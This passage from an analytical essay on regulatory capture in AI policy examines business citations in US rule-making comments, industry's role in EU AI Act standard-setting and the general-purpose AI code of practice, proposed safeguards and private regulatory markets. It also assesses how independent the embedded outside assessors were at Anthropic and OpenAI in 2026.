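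Business comments contained less research than other comments, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were flooding agencies with research. At equal length, comments from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment about ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate, while businesses relied mostly on websites.

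Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. More than half of the commenters the team examined had cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Of the research works that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict a statement in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research.

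Tran and colleagues conclude from these results that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They suggest that any such risk lies with the few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, rather than with industry as a whole. Their conclusion is limited to comments, and they also note that industry has big advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

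The conclusion is a sound answer to the claim that businesses overwhelm agencies with citations, but it does not refute Wagner's theory, in which volume is central. If a company files 100 pages with 100 citations and a university files five pages with 12, the university cites more than twice as much per page, but the agency has 20 times as many pages from the company to read. Comparing comments at equal length removes this difference. The team also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns and all attachments after the first. Mass campaigns don't necessarily favour industry, and the paper's example comes from an artist and a studio owner who objected to AI companies' use of their work. Some of the attachments, however, were research papers and other supporting documents, which can greatly increase what an agency must read.

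Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of an information advantage, because a citation often makes a claim easier to check. An uncited statement about how a company's own system behaves, which outsiders may be unable to check, is closer to the private knowledge that gives the firm its power in Dal Bó's model. The business group also includes firms of every kind, not only AI developers, so little can be inferred about OpenAI or Google from its average.

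The study doesn't trace the effect of comments on final rules, because many of the dockets have not led to a final rule. Even an agency's mention of a comment would be weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Businesses and their trade associations may also divide the work of commenting. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government documents at more than twice the rate, but they cited no more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms send informal comments while their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use. If so, treating the two as separate groups understates what industry as a whole supplies. But even trade associations did not cite more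 than civil society groups in comments of equal length, and the study has no evidence that firms and associations coordinated their comments.

### Who writes the EU's AI standards

In the EU, companies can take part in writing the detailed requirements themselves. The process for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, has four steps:

1. **The AI Act states a duty.** For example, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level. The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable.
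2. **A standards committee specifies the duty.** The European Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text, and national standards bodies vote on it.
3. **The Commission reviews the result.** If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. **Companies that follow the standard gain a "presumption of conformity".** Authorities then presume that they have met the duties that the standard covers.

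The standards are not mandatory, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) points out, but a company that ignores them has to show in some other way that it complies. Most companies will probably follow the standards because that is easier. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that such standards "form part of EU law". JTC 21, a non-government body, therefore has a regulatory function.

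A standards committee's choices can determine how much protection the public gets. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gives the example of biased data. A standard might require a certain number of steps to detect and address bias. A company could complete every step and comply with the law while its system still discriminated against people.

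CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory used LinkedIn and other online sources to identify 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

The list is incomplete and relies mostly on what people disclose about themselves. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts it at more than 1,000 across the working groups and national standards bodies. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have an obvious reason to disclose their role, since advertising that they help write its standards can attract clients, but Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume that some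 kinds of member were more likely to disclose than others.

Still, the main finding is probably right. The Commission itself told the group that industry "still represents the majority of participants". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also describes the members as largely from industry, and explains that universities and civil society groups may take part but often lack the resources or don't know they can. Better figures may be hard to get, because the European Commission has said it holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

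"Industry" covers more than Big Tech, though. More than half of the corporate representatives in the sample worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American ones. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that the standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms. The count can't test this because it puts companies of all sizes in one category, so a small medical-device maker is counted the same way as Microsoft.

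The Commission defends the role of companies by arguing that standards are highly technical and need their input. It adds that civil society clearly has more experts involved here than in standard-setting for other safety laws. People who have never built or tested an AI system would struggle to specify a workable test for one. But expertise in measuring an error rate does not qualify anyone to decide how many wrongful rejections of job applicants are acceptable. In JTC 21, the same people help decide both how to measure errors and how many to accept.

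A majority of seats doesn't prove control either, so evidence of what happens in meetings is more revealing. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Some said that a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position agreed by its national body.

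The most informative case is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who sat on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, said that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. The standard deals with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. It also treats risk as risk to the organisation, which could have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. JTC 21's members agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays. So there is testimony that companies tried to weaken a standard, and evidence that other members and the text of the Act constrained them.

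The Commission can also refuse to endorse a standard that falls short of the Act. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not draft or vote, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The standards were still in development when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. No matter how many seats industry holds, nobody can show that the outcome harms the public until a finished standard can be compared with what the Act requires.

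### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose AI, the EU first used a code of practice instead of standards. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part.

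Providers of general-purpose models attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, without other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that these companies had privileged access. Its later report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, accused large technology companies of weakening the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* also concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code.

Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, defended the first draft in 2024. They argued that it would make model providers, most of them from outside Europe, follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they were "uniquely placed to address". The providers' knowledge of their own models is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to consult them alone, because then no one can challenge a claim that a safeguard is too costly or technically impossible.

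Birhane and colleagues, citing other researchers, write that each stage diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. Comparing drafts provides better evidence than counting meetings because it shows that the text changed and in which direction. To establish capture, a researcher would also have to show that the companies' requests, rather than government pressure or the chairs' own judgement, caused the change, and that the public lost protection worth more than it cost.

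## Proposals to protect AI regulation from capture

The drafters of the EU's code consulted AI companies for knowledge that outsiders lacked, which also gave the companies a chance to shape the text. Most proposed safeguards face the same difficulty, since a rule that keeps companies at a distance can also cut officials off from knowledge they need. Wei and colleagues suggested safeguards against many of the mechanisms of influence they listed, but called the suggestions preliminary. The evidence for these safeguards comes mainly from other industries and interviewees' judgement, and none of it shows a safeguard preventing capture in AI policy.

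### Expertise, money and careers

A regulator with its own machine-learning experts can check a company's claims instead of relying on them. Wei and colleagues therefore want more technical capacity in government and suggest fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that develops measurement standards. One of their interviewees recommended public AI infrastructure, such as computers that officials and academics could use without a company's permission.

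Even with its own engineers and computers, an agency can't assess a safety test without seeing the results, so Wei and colleagues also propose reporting and monitoring requirements. These measures would cost money, and Ball doubts that legislators would provide it. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips often has support from both parties, but Ball reports that it lacks the funds to do the job properly and works with outdated computer systems.

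Independent grants and access to computing power and data would also make universities less dependent on companies. A researcher who can run a large experiment on public machines doesn't have to pick a question that interests a company. Governments and foundations have their own preferences, but a researcher with several possible funders can risk displeasing one of them.

Wei and colleagues recommend addressing the revolving door with stricter limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving government and better reviews of conflicts of interest. An interviewee said that these reviews are less rigorous in AI than in older fields because ethics offices don't know the industry or the kinds of jobs in it. Training could fix that fairly cheaply. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from financial regulation, also proposes a cooling-off period before officials can join AI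 laboratories.

Limits on later employment have a greater drawback, because they deter the people government most needs. Suppose an engineer could earn $1 million a year at an AI company or $200,000 as a regulator. Two years in government would mean $1.6 million in lost pay. If a two-year ban on returning to the industry then forced the engineer into another $200,000 job, the loss would double to $3.2 million, and much of the engineer's knowledge would be out of date when the ban ended. Wei and colleagues also suggest better public salaries, but even doubling the regulator's salary would leave a gap of $600,000 a year. Narrower bans deter fewer people but are easier to get around, as Cédric O's work on EU relations for Mistral showed.

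### Access, disclosure and culture

Outside groups gain most from access before a bill exists. One interviewee called this stage potentially the most important because it determines what the draft law looks like. Once a draft is out, a charity can ask for changes to a clause but can hardly change what the bill is about. Wei and colleagues suggest programmes that help consumers take part in AI policy. They also cite research supporting advisory boards and public advocates, who argue the public's case before an agency. Advisory boards can backfire if industry fills most of the seats.

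Consultation takes time, and companies can benefit from the delay because they operate without the rule in the meantime. A company that wants no regulation may therefore welcome a long, broad consultation. Wei and colleagues leave open how to involve more people without slowing policy too much.

The usual proposal for countering hidden lobbying is to require disclosure. Officials might have to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, for example, and companies might have to report the dinners they host. Most of the interviewees thought this would not be enough, and one expected disclosure of meetings to be only slightly effective. Another was more hopeful, citing the Lobbying Disclosure Act and the Foreign Agents Registration Act as American laws that work because the government enforces them strictly. Lobbyists can still change a legislator's mind in a meeting that is disclosed, but a record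 of what a company asked for, and when, would help researchers connect a change in a rule to the company's action, which is usually the hardest part of demonstrating capture.

Many interviewees considered cultural capture, which works through shared identity, personal networks and status, largely intractable. Laws that ban gifts don't stop officials from admiring a chief executive. The remaining options are to recruit policymakers from varied backgrounds, change agency culture and warn staff about cultural capture. Wei and colleagues offer no remedy for procedural obstruction, such as repeated lawsuits, and call for more research.

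### Binding rules and public campaigns

Birhane and colleagues want stronger measures. They draw on research on tobacco control to propose binding rules for contact between government and industry, separation of private interests from public decisions, and protection of academic research from industry influence. They take external checks on decision-makers and clear codes of conduct for public institutions from the OECD. They also want people to declare conflicts of interest when taking part in rule-making or publishing research on AI's effects on society.

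The comparison with tobacco is limited because health officials could raise cigarette taxes without much technical help from cigarette makers, whereas an official who designs a test for a new AI model may need information that only its developer has. Strict limits on contact would therefore hinder AI regulators more. Requiring officials to meet companies on the record, with other groups in the room, would hinder them less and would address the main objection to the closed workshops on the EU's code.

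Birhane and colleagues recognise that such safeguards are hard to introduce where capture is already under way, so they also recommend public campaigning. They cite research that found strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence that it can influence voting and what politicians say. They also credit public organising with helping to change the US position in 2021 on waiving international patent rules for COVID-related health technologies. None of this evidence shows that campaigns protect a regulator from industry over many years, and Birhane and colleagues admit that efforts against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short.

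*AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explicitly anti-capitalist policy, with democratic control over technological infrastructure. That would weaken private companies' power over the rules, but a government that controls AI infrastructure has its own reasons to regulate it lightly.

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* reviews a few existing proposals for reducing the risk of capture and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. This criticism applies to many of the safeguards above, which often come with no explanation of who would enforce them against a company or official who resists.

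### Doing without a central regulator

Some scholars would rather limit a regulator's power, so that companies have less to capture. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* gives another reason for limits: the regulator itself could become a threat. It might, for example, demand secret access to AI systems or punish companies that fall out of political favour.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments leave day-to-day regulation to competing private regulators. Ball's framework draws heavily on theirs but makes participation voluntary. Dickinson would rely mostly on the general law of injury, contract and fraud, which courts already apply to everyone.

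| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Dickinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes detailed rules | Licensed private regulators, to meet goals that government sets | Licensed private bodies | Judges, case by case |
| Do companies have to take part? | Yes, but they choose their regulator and can switch | No, but those that join gain protection from lawsuits over users' misuse | Yes, like everyone else |
| Check on weak oversight | Government audits each regulator's results | Government can revoke a body's licence | Victims can sue |

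The danger in any such market is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, answers that government would set the public goals, so private regulators would compete to sell their services but not on how far they achieve those goals. This works if government can measure whether the goals are met. A regulator of AI in hiring might have to show that the systems it oversees don't discriminate, for example, and government could check this with data on thousands of applicants. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe is much harder to audit, because a faulty one may look the same as a working one until it fails.

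Under Ball's proposal, if the government revokes a private body's licence, every company that the body certified loses its protection from lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. The strength of that reason depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lax body saves a company $20 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $1 billion. If the company puts the chance of revocation at 1% a year, its expected annual loss is $10 million, so it gains by using the lax body. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 million, and the company would do better to go elsewhere. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. If most of the leading developers used the same body, officials might hesitate to punish them all at once, and developers who knew this would have less reason to avoid a lax body.

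To keep the private bodies independent, Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would shrink the pool of experts, just as they would in government. Capture would also matter more than in an ordinary audit, because oversight would be weak and people harmed by the misuse of a model would usually have no claim against the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

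Dickinson's approach avoids setting up a specialised agency for AI companies to influence. An industry also has less at stake in the general law of fraud than in a statute written for it. But Ball, who shares Dickinson's distrust of central regulators, thinks courts are poorly suited to governing the development of advanced AI. Most injury cases are dismissed or settled and so set no precedent, and only about half of the money awarded reaches victims. Lobbying can also shape general law. Since the 1980s, many American states have capped damages and given companies new defences. Courts probably work best for frequent, easily traced harms and worst for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

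None of the three proposals removes the need for a competent state. Hadfield and Freedman acknowledge in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance can't perform some functions of government. Officials still have to set the goals, issue the licences and notice when a private regulator fails, and companies can lobby those officials too. An article in Lawfare argues instead for an older model from American finance, in which an industry body such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority polices its members under federal supervision.

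Companies can also capture private regulators in much the same way as public ones. Wei and colleagues warn that AI auditors may not be independent enough, and that friendly contact can affect their judgement, as it often did in finance before 2008. When *Regulatory Markets* appeared, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies would have been customers in the market Hadfield and Clark proposed, though this doesn't count against their arguments.

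### Accusations of capture as a political tool

A company that wants fewer rules can gain by accusing others of capture. Wei and colleagues, citing a 2022 article by Susan Yackee, question whether some accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests are sincere. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders have since helped fund the campaign for light AI regulation. The R Street Institute makes a similar argument, using the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to warn that incumbents could exploit fears about AI safety.

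Laura Adler's 2021 article *Framing disruption* gives an example of this tactic from outside AI, arguing that talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. If people see taxi rules as a favour to taxi owners, a newcomer that wants to escape the rules can present itself as the public's ally.

An accusation of capture can be true even when the accuser stands to benefit, and taxi rules may have protected taxi owners. But a self-interested accusation needs the same evidence as any other claim of capture. If an industry got a useful rule repealed by persuading policymakers that it was a product of capture, the repeal would itself be corrosive capture.

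### The outside assessors of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to let outside assessors work inside their offices. A company that softened one of the assessors' reports might capture regulation if legislators accepted the reports in place of binding rules. Otherwise it would not, because the assessors do not enforce any law.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic itself chose METR, under criteria that rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The criteria remove the simplest motive to please Anthropic, but METR still depends on the company for access and would have much less to report without that access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't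 veto METR's publications but can require redactions.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't check Anthropic's reason for withholding it. That reason may well be right, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same one.

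OpenAI's terms are tighter. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Assessors that hope to be invited back have some reason to be agreeable. Apollo Research secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow review as a full one.

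Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concludes that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. A drawback of fuller access is that it brings assessors closer to company staff. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about auditors who merely attend the same events as staff, and assessors who share an office with staff for months will have far more contact with them.

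Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its pilot fulfils its commitments under the accord. But both companies picked their own assessors, and a company that does so can look for a more agreeable one next time. The government could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that no auditor's income would depend on one client's goodwill. Officials would then need enough expertise to choose well, and companies would have a new reason to lobby them.
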